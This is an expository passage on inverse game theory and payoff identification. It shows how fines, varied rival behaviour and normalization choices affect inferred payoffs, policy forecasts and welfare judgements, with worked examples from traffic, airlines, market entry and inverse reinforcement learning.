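### A fine of known size

A known payment makes the right-hand side nonzero. In the earlier example of two drivers who each independently go a third of the time, their play is consistent with every point on the line *h* = −2*g*, including the benchmark, its reversal and zero.

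Now the city imposes a fine of 0.5 for going, and each driver's frequency of going falls to 1/6. The drivers still take both actions, so they must still be indifferent, which means that the expected gain from going equals the fine:

$$\tfrac56 g + \tfrac16 h = 0.5.$$

Substituting *h* = −2*g* gives *g*/2 = 0.5, so *g* = 1 and *h* = −2. Zero payoffs would make the left-hand side 0, and the reversed payoffs would make it −0.5, so neither fits. The fine also sets the scale, because the observer now measures the drivers' gains in the same units as the fine.

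In general, if a player receives a known payment *t*(*x*) for taking action *x*, the deviation inequality becomes

$$D_{xy}(u) \ \ge\ \sigma_i(x)\,\big[\,t(y) - t(x)\,\big],$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the probability that the player takes *x*. Suppose the drivers in the three-way play keep obeying the signal under the fine of 0.5. Then *g* must be at least 0.5. This works like a margin, but it comes from behaviour instead of an assumption about how strong incentives are.

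The observer can find both gains by varying the payment. Benchmark drivers start to disobey instructions to go when the fine exceeds *g*, which is 1. If the city instead pays drivers to go, they start to disobey instructions to stop when the payment exceeds −(*g* + *h*)/2, which is 0.5. These two thresholds give *g* = 1 and *h* = −2.

A payment that is too large is much less informative. After a fine of 2, the independent drivers would never go, which shows only that *g* is at most 2. Drivers with zero payoffs would also stop going, so the record would no longer rule out zero payoffs, as it does when some drivers still go despite the fine.

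### Paying players who are still learning

Finding a threshold this way assumes that players respond to a payment at once. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* drops that assumption and considers players who learn from experience, requiring only that their average regret tends to zero. Their response to the current payment can depend on all the earlier ones. A player who has so far done better than any fixed action would have can behave arbitrarily for a while and still meet this requirement, so a search for the threshold may give the wrong answer.

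The proposed method treats payment as a contest between the observer and the player. For example, a driver at a crossing where the other driver always stops gains 1 more from going than from stopping. After centring, the utilities are ½ for Go and −½ for Stop. The observer adjusts the payments, which also sum to zero, to reduce the driver's total reward (utility plus payment), while the driver learns to increase it. If going still yields more in total, the driver goes more often, and the observer lowers the payment for going. In the only equilibrium, the payments are −½ for Go and ½ for Stop, which cancel the utilities. The observer therefore estimates the utilities by reversing the sign of the average payments. Adding ½ to both payments would avoid charging the driver without changing any incentive.

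With several players, the observer uses private signals to separate the learning problems. The number of rounds needed for a precision of ε grows as a power of the number of joint actions, divided by ε². Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, lower the exponent. For two players with two actions each, this reduces the bound from 32,768/ε² to 32/ε², ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. They also extend the approach to games with several stages, in which the observer sees only the path that play took.

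The payments depend only on what the player does, so neither method can recover the non-strategic part of the payoffs.

### Rivals who change their behaviour

An observer who can't pay the players may still see them face rivals who behave differently in different places or periods. Liu and Lin work out how much of this variation is necessary when firms interact over many periods. Each firm knows the state of its market and receives private cost shocks. The observer knows the distribution of these shocks, which sets the scale of payoffs, and how much each firm discounts the future. A firm's choices reflect both its current profit and the value of the states that may follow, which creates two separate obstacles.

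One obstacle is a discounted form of potential shaping. Give every state *x* a potential ψ(*x*), and change the firm's payoff in that state by

$$\psi(x) - \beta \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a, b)\,\psi(x'),$$

where β is the discount factor and *P* is the transition law, the probability of each next state given the firm's action *a* and the rival's action *b*. The change in current profit and the change in future value add up to ψ(*x*) for every action, so the firm's choices stay the same. This is true whatever the rival does, so observing more rival behaviour does not help. A second transition law does, because a change that cancels under one law generally does not cancel under another.

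The other obstacle is that the firm responds to an average over the rival's actions. Suppose the firm receives an extra payoff regardless of its own action. Under policy A, the rival is active 25% of the time in both markets. Under policy B, it is active 50% of the time in the quiet market and 75% in the busy one.

| | Rival inactive | Rival active | Average under policy A | Average under policy B |
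|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet market** | −1 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| **Busy market** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Under each policy, the extra payoff has the same average in both markets, so it gives the firm no reason to steer towards either one, and no change in the transition law could reveal it. A policy that keeps the rival active half the time in both markets would produce averages of 3 and 2. The firm would then have a reason to prefer the quiet market, and its choices could reveal that preference.

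Counting these hidden payoffs gives the number of policies an observer needs. Let there be *M* states and *K* independent rival features, including a constant. A payoff that does not depend on the firm's own action then has *MK* coefficients. It stays hidden if its average is equal across all *M* states under each observed policy, which imposes *M* − 1 equations per policy. With *E* policies, at least *MK* − (*M* − 1)*E* dimensions remain hidden. One dimension always remains, since adding a constant to every payoff never changes behaviour. The observer therefore needs at least

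$$E = \left\lceil \frac{MK-1}{M-1} \right\rceil$$

different rival policies. Liu and Lin prove that this many can be enough if the observer also sees two transition laws.

In the smallest case, with two states and two actions per firm, the formula gives three policies, and the firm's payoff function has eight entries. In Liu and Lin's worked example, three policies under one transition law determine six of the payoff function's eight dimensions. A second transition law determines the seventh, so only the constant remains undetermined.

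The second law is necessary only when the payoff can depend on the rivals' actions without restriction. Restricting that dependence also reduces the number of policies required. With six rivals who can each be active or inactive, an unrestricted payoff needs 65 policies if there are enough states, but eight suffice if the rivals' effects add up.

### Identified does not mean measured

The policies can meet the required count even if they barely differ. A rival who is active with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 provides three distinct policies, but data from them may be almost useless in practice.

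In the crossing, suppose an observer estimates a driver's expected gain from going when the other driver goes 50% of the time, and again when the other goes 50.1% of the time. The two gains differ by one thousandth of *g* − *h*, so an error of 0.01 in the estimated difference becomes an error of 10 in the estimate of *g* − *h*, whose true value is 3.

Liu and Lin prove that no design can avoid this problem. Let $\eta$ be the largest distance between the observed rival policies and a common baseline, and let $d$ be the largest number of rivals whose actions interact in the payoff. If the payoff is identified at all, the strength of the data in the weakest direction is at most proportional to $\eta^d$, so the required sample size grows at least as fast as $\eta^{-2d}$ as $\eta$ shrinks. If $\eta$ is a tenth as large, an observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure the separate effects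 of rivals, and about 10,000 times as much to measure how two rivals interact. Further transition laws do not change these rates.

Their study of American Airlines and Southwest divides the records from 2016 to 2019 into six groups by period and route length. American's payoff function has 48 unknowns, one for each combination of 12 market states, two actions for American and two for Southwest. The data determine 42 of its dimensions, out of a possible 47.

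The identified dimensions include some effects of Southwest's presence, but even the best-measured of these has the interval of 52.7 logit units mentioned earlier, whereas American's observed behaviour spans 8.9. An increase of one logit unit multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by about 2.7. Liu and Lin's rough scaling implies that narrowing the interval to the observed range would take about 35 times as much information. The data do not reject a model in which American's payoff does not depend on Southwest.

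Some of the apparent variation in Southwest's behaviour is also sampling noise. The median combination of group and market state contains eight observations. Liu and Lin tried five ways of dividing the data, and in three of them Southwest's behaviour varied no more across groups than chance would explain.

### Choosing the opponent's behaviour

An observer who takes part in the game can create the variation deliberately. In the game between a leader and a noisy follower that Bergerault and colleagues study, the follower's payoff is a weighted sum of known features. Let $\psi_\mu(b)$ be the average features of the follower's action *b* when the leader plays the strategy μ, and let $\nu_\mu(b)$ be the probability that the follower chooses it. The logit form of quantal response then gives

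$$\big[\,\psi_\mu(b) - \psi_\mu(b_1)\,\big]\cdot w \;=\; \tau \ln\frac{\nu_\mu(b)}{\nu_\mu(b_1)}$$

for every action *b* other than a reference action $b_1$. A follower with *k* actions therefore provides *k* − 1 linear equations for the weights *w*. The leader must know the noise level τ.

Observing more responses to the same strategy makes the right-hand sides more precise but adds no equations, so even unlimited data on one strategy may not be enough. In an extreme example that Bergerault and colleagues simulated, only one of the leader's many actions affects the follower's payoff, so a leader who never takes that action learns nothing about the follower's preferences.

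Changing the opponent's strategy adds equations for the player's payoffs. In a driving simulator, an observer could control the other car and record how often a driver goes. If the other car always stopped, a benchmark driver with τ = 1 would go 73% of the time, because the log odds of going would be *g* = 1. If the other car always went, the log odds would be *h* = −2, and the driver would go 12% of the time. The observer could calculate both gains from these two frequencies. A driver with zero payoffs would go half the time in both cases.

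To choose each strategy, Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm computes the weights that make the follower's responses so far most likely, then searches for the strategy whose response should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. It favours strategies under which a small change in the uncertain weights would noticeably change the follower's choices.

The measure of success is how much the leader loses from using the estimated weights instead of the true ones. After *N* adaptively chosen strategies, this loss is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in the hardest games. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many strategies. The guarantee requires an initial exploration phase, whose length can grow exponentially as the follower's choices become less noisy.

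A more realistic test simulated anti-poaching patrols in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The rangers have 23 patrol schedules and the poachers have 23 targets. The poachers' features are the share of time a target is patrolled, the target's value, and the product of the two. Their true weights are 0, 1 and −⅔, so full coverage reduces a target's worth to a poacher by two thirds. The inverse noise level is about 2.165.

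With up to 1,600 observed poacher actions and 50 repetitions, the active method roughly matched or outperformed every alternative for the original patrol objective, including methods that could observe the rangers and poachers at an equilibrium. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers used the estimated weights to plan patrols for ten other objectives. The initial exploration phase made little difference. Because the simulated poachers follow the assumed model exactly, the experiment tests how to gather data when the features and noise are known, but doesn't test whether real poachers fit the model.

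### Separating altruism from a player's own reward

Changing the group in which a player acts can also help to separate motives. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each player cares about their own reward and, to some degree, about the others' rewards. In a group of *n* players, player *i*'s payoff is

$$R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} r_k(s,a_k),$$

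where *s* is the state, $r_i$ is the player's own reward and $\lambda_i$ is the player's altruism. A selfish player has $\lambda_i = 0$, and a player with a negative value wants the others to do badly.

Altruism of this form would be undetectable in a game with a single step, because the sum depends only on what the other players do and is therefore a non-strategic payoff. Over several steps, a player can affect the others' future rewards by changing the state, for instance by passing a colleague an ingredient or blocking the cooking pot. But an observer who sees only one group may be unable to tell whether a player acts for their own benefit or for a colleague's.

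Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each player in two groups can resolve this ambiguity. If the states change differently enough from group to group, an observer can use noisy equilibrium play to recover each player's altruism exactly and their own reward up to a constant. It is enough to have one more player than the group size. For example, three cooks who work in pairs form three groups, and each cook appears in two of them.

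They tested this in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, observing all three pairs instead of one, with the same total amount of data, reduced the error in altruism from 0.076 to 0.008 and the error in the cooks' own rewards from 0.225 to 0.016. In randomly generated games, the same method's error in altruism fell from 0.352 to 0.024. Another of their methods improved only from 0.059 to 0.040, so the benefit of seeing more groups depends partly on how the observer estimates the rewards.

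The proof requires that players know one another's rewards and that each player is equally altruistic towards all the others. A cook who helps one colleague but obstructs another has different preferences in each one's group, so comparing the groups could mislead the observer.

### The same preferences in every game

All of these methods assume that the players' preferences stay the same from one game to the next. Without this assumption, the observer has a separate inverse problem for each game, and trivial explanations become possible again. Suppose the drivers had zero payoffs before the fine and then came to value moving at 0.5. With *g* = *h* = 0.5, they would be indifferent under the fine, so any frequency of going would fit, including 1/6.

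Some evidence supports the assumption. The economist Ernst Fehr and his co-authors sorted people into three types by how they weigh other people's payoffs, and found that individuals' types were stable over time. But introducing a payment can change the behaviour being measured. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. The number of late parents rose significantly and did not fall after the centres removed the fine. As the title suggests, parents may have come to treat the fine as the price of a service.

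A similar reaction at the crossing would produce badly wrong estimates. Suppose a fine of 0.5 led drivers to go half the time instead of a third of the time. An observer who assumed constant preferences would combine *h* = −2*g* with ½*g* + ½*h* = 0.5 and infer *g* = −1 and *h* = 2. These values would mean that drivers prefer crashing to giving way.

Comparing markets or periods carries the same risk. Liu and Lin acknowledge that their airline groups differ in fuel prices and mix of routes, so American's payoffs may differ between groups. Differences in the mix of routes can also look like changes in Southwest's behaviour, even if Southwest behaves the same way on every type of route.

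Further games allow a partial check. If *g* = 1 and *h* = −2, a fine of 0.25 should lead each driver to go a quarter of the time. A different frequency would show that the drivers' preferences had changed or that they were not playing the assumed equilibrium, but it would not show which.

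## How the chosen restriction changes predictions and welfare judgements

An observer usually selects a payoff function for a further purpose, such as forecasting behaviour after a change or deciding which traffic light is best for the drivers. The record of play determines some of the resulting conclusions, but others depend on the normalization, margin or feature list used to select the payoffs, and a different choice could reverse them.

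### Conclusions that survive a change of restriction

Two payoff functions that fit the same play may differ only in scale, or only in their non-strategic part, which depends solely on the other players' actions. They may also imply different incentives, such as different ratios of *h* to *g* at the crossing. The table shows how each difference affects five kinds of conclusion.

| Conclusion | Different scale | Different non-strategic part | Different incentives |
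|---|---|---|---|
| A player's best response to given opponents | same | same | can change |
| The set of equilibria | same | same | can change |
| The response to a payment of known size | can change | same | can change |
| Which of two joint plays a player prefers | same | can change | can change |
| Which of two players gains more from a change | can change | can change | can change |

Some welfare comparisons also stay the same when the non-strategic part of the payoffs changes. If the other players' actions occur with the same frequencies in two plays, a non-strategic payoff has the same average in both and cancels from the comparison. For example, the other driver goes a third of the time both in the three-way play and when each driver independently goes with probability ⅓. Coordination raises a driver's average payoff from 4⅔ to 5 under the benchmark, and from 0 to ⅓ under the table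 built from "I move" and "collision". The benefit is ⅓ in both cases, although the observer still doesn't know what a third of a unit is worth.

### When the signal fails

Suppose the light at the crossing breaks and the drivers have to choose independently. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each goes with the probability *p* that makes going and stopping equally good:

$$(1-p)\,g + p\,h = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{g}{g-h}.$$

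If the observer scales the gains so that |*g*| + |*h*| = 1, the denominator is 1 for any payoffs that fit the three-way play, and *p* equals *g*. Each of the four ways of measuring the largest margin therefore gives a different forecast.

| Payoffs chosen by | Each driver goes | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest conditional gain | 25% | 6.3% |
| Smallest gain weighted by probability | 33% | 11.1% |
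| Angle to the boundary, in *g* and *h* | 29% | 8.6% |
| Angle to the boundary, in the feature weights | 24% | 5.6% |
| Any payoffs that fit | 0% to 50% | 0% to 25% |

The four forecasts lie within ten percentage points of one another because all four methods choose a point well inside the same wedge. Their agreement does not show that the answer is robust, since the data are equally consistent with drivers who never go without a signal and with drivers who go half the time and crash at one crossing in four.

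Rescaling the payoffs does not change these forecasts, because *p* depends only on the ratio of *h* to *g*. The benchmark game also has two equilibria in which one driver always goes and the other always stops. The payoffs do not determine which equilibrium the drivers would reach, so even an observer who knew the ratio would need another assumption to predict their behavior.

### A fine and a percentage cut

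A fine of *t* for going lowers both gains by *t*, so the equilibrium probability becomes $(g-t)/(g-h)$, or zero if the fine exceeds *g*. Under the benchmark, a fine of 0.5 lowers this probability from ⅓ to ⅙.

Now suppose the observer has recovered the right ratio but normalized the gains to (⅓, −⅔), and reads these numbers as money. A fine of 0.5 then exceeds the whole gain from going on a clear road, so the observer predicts that nobody will go. They would also conclude that a fine just above ⅓ is enough to stop all traffic, when the city would need one above 1. Each normalized unit is worth three units of money, but the observer can't learn this from the original record. They can still predict the direction of the effect, because under any payoffs that fit the three-way play, a fine does not increase going in this equilibrium. To predict its size, they need to learn the scale from other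 evidence, such as behaviour under an earlier fine.

Stating the policy as a percentage avoids the problem of scale, but the prediction then depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. The benchmark table and the table built from features imply identical behaviour before any change. Suppose a change at the crossing multiplies every payoff from going by 0.9 and leaves the payoffs from stopping alone. In the benchmark table, going alone falls from 7 to 6.3 while a crash stays at 0, so the gains become 0.3 and −2, and each driver goes 13% of the time. In the table built from features, going alone falls from 1 to 0.9 and a crash changes from −2 to −1.8, so the gains become 0.9 and −1.8, and each driver still goes 33% of the time.

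### Mutual defection that looks better than cooperation

Welfare judgements can be wrong even when the observer knows every incentive exactly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

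| One player's payoff | Original | Centred over own actions | Cooperation set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Only the other defects | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only this player defects | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In every column, defecting raises a player's payoff by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But in both normalized columns, mutual defection gives each player a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, so an observer who treated those payoffs as welfare would see no dilemma.

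Any dominant action causes the same problem. If a convention sets some fixed average of a player's own-action payoffs to zero, the dominant action gets zero or more whatever the others do. In a two-action game, the dominated action gets zero or less, so the equilibrium always looks at least as good as the outcome in which everyone gives up their dominant action.

At the crossing, the same error would change the choice of traffic light. Compare the three-way play again with the alternating light, which always sends exactly one driver through. Let *s* be a driver's payoff from stopping when the other also stops, and *r* the payoff from stopping when the other goes. The alternating light changes a driver's average payoff by

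$$\frac{g - (s - r)}{6}.$$

In the benchmark, *s* − *r* is 4 and the change is −½. With the payoff from stopping set to zero, *s* − *r* is 0, so the change becomes +⅙ and the engineer should install the alternating light. The difference *s* − *r* is how much a stopped driver prefers the other driver to stop too. It is entirely non-strategic, so it cannot be inferred from drivers' choices at the crossing.

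Comparing the two drivers' payoffs requires another assumption. If stopping is worth 0 to both, and going alone is worth 1 to the first driver and 2 to the second, giving one of the first driver's turns to the second raises the total payoff by 1. If the observer normalizes each driver's gains separately, and the gains have the same ratios for both drivers, the drivers look identical and the transfer appears to leave the total unchanged.

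### The value of leaving a market

Economists who study market entry face these choices in applied work. A firm's decisions depend on its entry cost, its fixed cost of operating and its scrap value, which it recovers when it leaves. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) shows that the usual records of entry and exit cannot separate these three and reveal only two combinations of them: the entry cost minus the scrap value, and the fixed cost plus the entry cost minus the discounted expected scrap value one period later.

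Researchers usually set the scrap value to zero, and sometimes the fixed cost instead. If they set the scrap value to zero, the estimated "entry cost" is the true entry cost minus the true scrap value. If they set the fixed cost to zero, the estimate includes the present value of the fixed costs the firm would pay if it stayed in the market forever.

Neither convention affects forecasts of behaviour after a known amount, such as an entry tax, is added to one of the costs. This doesn't contradict the example of the fine, because Aguirregabiria and Suzuki assume that the researcher has already measured variable profits from prices and quantities, which puts the whole model in units of money. The convention does affect forecasts if the discount factor changes, or if the scrap value depends on something that will evolve differently in future, such as the price of land.

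The numerical example concerns shops or hotels that must own land. In one region, land costs 10 on average, and the researcher asks what would happen if land prices there followed the pattern of a region where the average is 9. The table shows the chance that a firm is in the market, averaged over land prices.

| | Original prices | Lower prices, true model | Lower prices, scrap value set to zero |
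|---|---|---|---|
| Potential entrant | 7.1% | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| Incumbent | 94.7% | 96.5% | 97.9% |

At any given land price, the normalized model gets the direction of the change wrong. It predicts that the chance of entry at a price of 10 will rise from 5.3% to 7.3%, whereas the true chance falls. In the true model, entering costs 16.5 at that price and leaving returns 10.5, so if land is likely to become cheaper, a potential entrant has a reason to wait and an incumbent has a reason to sell now. In the normalized model, entering costs 6, which hardly varies with the price of land, and much of the effect of land is moved into the fixed cost of operating. Cheaper land then means lower running costs in future, which gives firms a reason to be in the market today.

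With these invented parameters, zero is an especially poor guess because a departing firm recovers 96% of the price of its land. The bias would be smaller for a business whose assets have little resale value.

### Which policy forecasts depend on the zero point

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) extends the analysis to almost any change in a single decision-maker's problem. With *A* actions and *X* states, there are *AX* payoffs but only (*A* − 1)*X* independent choice frequencies, so the researcher must supply *X* restrictions. Any set of restrictions that completes the model is equivalent to fixing the payoff of one reference action in every state. A forecast is safe if it is the same for all values of those reference payoffs.

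| Change | Does the forecast of behaviour depend on the reference payoffs? |
|---|---|
| Known amounts added to payoffs | no |
| Removal of an action, with the states unchanged | no |
| A new known distribution of private shocks | no |
| A percentage change in one action's payoffs | yes |
| One group receives another group's payoffs | yes, except in special cases |
| States evolve differently | yes, except in special cases |

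These results assume that the researcher knows the discount factor and the original distribution of the shocks. Correct assumptions about the form of payoffs can make more forecasts safe, including many published forecasts of the kind in the last row.

In a simulation of firm entry, the predicted effect of a percentage subsidy depends on which payoff the researcher sets to zero. If the researcher sets fixed costs to zero, operating looks very profitable, so the estimated entry cost and scrap value must both be high to match the observed choices. A subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost is then too large, and the model predicts that firms will repeatedly enter and leave to benefit from it. If the researcher sets the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry cost may be negative. A percentage subsidy would move a negative cost toward zero, which makes entry less attractive,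 so the predicted effect can have the wrong sign.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also test whether the restriction matters for American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Paul Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Using data on land resale prices, the researchers estimated those costs and rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted opposite responses to an increase in the cost of replanting, such as a tax on fertilizer would cause.

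Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that a welfare judgement needs further conditions even when the forecast of behaviour is the same under every choice of reference payoffs. Similarly, in a game, an observer who knows a player's payoffs up to a constant can work out the player's best response to any given opponents, as Liu and Lin note, but not the player's absolute welfare.

### When the other players respond too

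In a game, a policy that is safe for one decision-maker may become unsafe because the other players change their behaviour. In the crossing example with noisy drivers, suppose each driver independently goes a third of the time and the noise level τ is known to be 1. The payoffs must then satisfy 2*g* + *h* = −2.08, which is true of both (*g*, *h*) = (1, −4.08) and (−1, −0.08). If the city fines one driver 0.5 for going and the other still goes a third of the time, both pairs predict that the fined driver will go 23% of the time. If the city fines both drivers and each adjusts to the other, the first pair predicts that each will go 28% of the time and the second predicts 21%. These predictions differ because the original data determine only the average gain from going against an opponent who goes a third of the time, and neither driver goes that often after the fines.

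*On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2017) gives an example in which two models that produce the same behaviour make opposite predictions about the effect of raising the entry cost by 0.25. Two firms decide each period whether to be active in a market. In the true model, a firm alone in the market earns 1.2 and a firm with an active rival loses 1.2, apart from an entry cost of 0.2 and a scrap value of 0.1. The alternative model sets every payoff to zero unless both firms are active, with the other four payoffs chosen to reproduce the same behaviour.

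| Chance that a firm is active | Before | Rival's behaviour held fixed, both models | New equilibrium, true model | New equilibrium, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm was active | 0.576 | 0.527 | 0.634 | 0.516 |
| Only this firm was active | 0.842 | 0.875 | 0.983 | 0.836 |

In the true model, the higher cost makes future competition less likely, so a firm has more reason to enter an empty market. In the alternative model, a firm earns nothing when it is alone, so the prospect of fewer rivals is unattractive.

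Few economists would propose the alternative model, because its highest payoff, 1.51, goes to an established firm at the moment a rival joins it. The example proves that a model can fit perfectly and still give the wrong sign, but it doesn't show how large the error would be among plausible models. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture that forecasts in dynamic games generally depend on the restriction, because most policies change what players expect of their rivals.

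### Anchor actions in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the same device and often describe it more favourably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that a standard econometric model of dynamic choice and the entropy-based form of inverse reinforcement learning are the same model under different names. In each state *x*, the observer picks an anchor action $a_x$ and sets its reward to zero. The value of each state then follows from how often the agent chooses the anchor:

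$$V(x) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x') \mid x, a_x\big] - \ln \pi(a_x \mid x).$$

Here β is the discount factor, π gives the choice probabilities, and *x*′ is the next state. The rewards of the other actions follow from

$$R(x,a) = V(x) + \ln \pi(a \mid x) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x') \mid x, a\big].$$

Kang calls setting the anchor's payoff to zero "a normalization, not a restriction", because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. In their 2017 paper, Kalouptsidi and colleagues call it "a substantive assumption", because it implies that the anchor's payoff is the same in every state. The descriptions differ because one concerns what the model can represent and the other concerns what is assumed about the true payoffs. For any true rewards, potential shaping produces an equivalent set in which the anchor's payoff is zero, so the model can always match behaviour under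 the existing rules for moving between states. If those rules change, the equivalence can fail.

In the earlier choice between a bridge and a tunnel, for example, one set of equivalent rewards subtracted 10 when the driver reached the bridge and added it back on the next leg. If the driver's workplace moved to the bridge, the trip would end before the 10 was added back. A program using those rewards would wrongly predict that the driver is reluctant to go to work.

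Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, is designed to recover, without an anchor, rewards that transfer to new environments. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Kang shows that this assumption determines the reward up to a constant if actions have predictable results, the states are connected closely enough and the training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return. The assumption also rules out any direct penalty for taking an action, so it restricts preferences in a way that an anchor does not.

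### Recovered rewards against new opponents

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a program using recovered rewards performs against different opponents. Their method infers each player's reward separately while holding the others' behaviour fixed. They proved that the observed play is then approximately an equilibrium under the recovered rewards.

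The method was first tested on a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 10 in a crash. In the recorded play, one driver always swerved and the other always went straight. The method assumed that each driver's rewards depend only on that driver's own action, and that the absolute values of all the rewards sum to 1. It gave the first driver about 0.26 for swerving and −0.25 for going straight, and the second driver about 0.27 for going straight and −0.23 for swerving. These rewards fit the recorded play with no regret, but they describe two drivers with compatible tastes instead of a conflict. If the second driver met someone with the same recovered rewards, both would go straight and crash.

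A larger test used simulated first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The four bidders had average valuations between 1 and 2. After learning from these auctions, the program played as the first bidder against rivals whose average valuations were lower by 1. The table gives the bidder's average payoff.

| How the bidder was modelled | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
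|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copy of the original bidding rule | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Reward learned by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Known auction formula with an unknown valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Bids based on the network's reward earned 13% less than bids based on the true payoffs against the original rivals, and 21% less against the weaker ones. Bids based on the known formula earned only 1% to 2% less in either case. Copying the old bids earned 19% less against the original rivals and 17% less against the weaker ones, but the spread across runs is too wide to show that copying beat the network against the weaker rivals. Because the formula was correct by construction, the experiment shows that knowing the structure of payoffs helps, but does not show how much assuming the wrong structure would hurt.

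Fu and colleagues propose a criterion for rewards that transfer: against any opponents, the best achievable payoff should be nearly the same under the recovered reward as under the true one. As written, this compares the size of the best payoff rather than which action achieves it. A recovered reward that adds 5 to every payoff fails the criterion, although no choice would change. Swapping the payoff rows for Go and Stop reverses every strict best response but still satisfies the criterion exactly. Comparing the best actions, or the true payoff lost by following the recovered reward, would avoid both problems.

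### Normalizing or reporting the whole range

Researchers can justify normalizing because they rarely need to know every payoff. If they want to predict how firms will respond to a known tax and rivals' behaviour stays fixed, all the payoffs that fit the data give the same answer, so there is no need to separate entry costs from scrap values. The economists James Heckman and Salvador Navarro warned that dynamic choice models seemed to leave evidence "at the whim of investigator choices". Kalouptsidi and colleagues quote this warning and reply that each forecast should be judged separately. For a single decision-maker, a researcher can often check in advance whether the restriction matters, using only the proposed change and data on how states evolve. In a dynamic game, the researcher must first solve for the new equilibrium.

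Choices do not reveal the level of payoffs, so welfare judgements need a convention or an outside measurement. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest using the sale prices of firms, where available. This replaces an arbitrary zero with data, but it requires an assumption about how buyers and sellers bargain.

A researcher can instead report every answer the data allow. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show how weak assumptions, such as non-negative costs and scrap values, can bound the unknown quantities. In their land example, when the land price is 10, these assumptions put the entry cost between 6 and 24.5. The two usual normalizations give the ends of this range, 6 if the scrap value is set to zero and 24.5 if the fixed cost is set to zero. A researcher who used either one would report an extreme as the estimate, although the true value is 16.5.

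Researchers can calculate ranges for forecasts as well as for payoffs. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* does this with constrained optimization in a simulation of firm entry and a study of exports by Colombian plants. It shows how the ranges shrink as researchers add restrictions, so readers can see how much of the precision comes from each assumption.

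At the crossing, each driver's predicted probability of going when there is no signal ranges from 0% to 50%. If the drivers have also obeyed a signal that stops both of them half the time and sends each through alone a quarter of the time, the range narrows to 0% to 33%. A city that can tolerate crashes in one in nine encounters could act on that range without choosing a single payoff function, provided it accepts the equilibrium assumption.

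Without a limit on non-strategic payoffs, the range of possible welfare effects is too wide to use, because the alternating light could raise or lower the drivers' welfare by any amount. The engineer can still report that the decision depends on whether *s* − *r* is less than *g*, in which case the alternating light is better for a driver. More records of who stopped and who went would not help to settle this, but asking drivers how much they mind waiting while someone else goes could.
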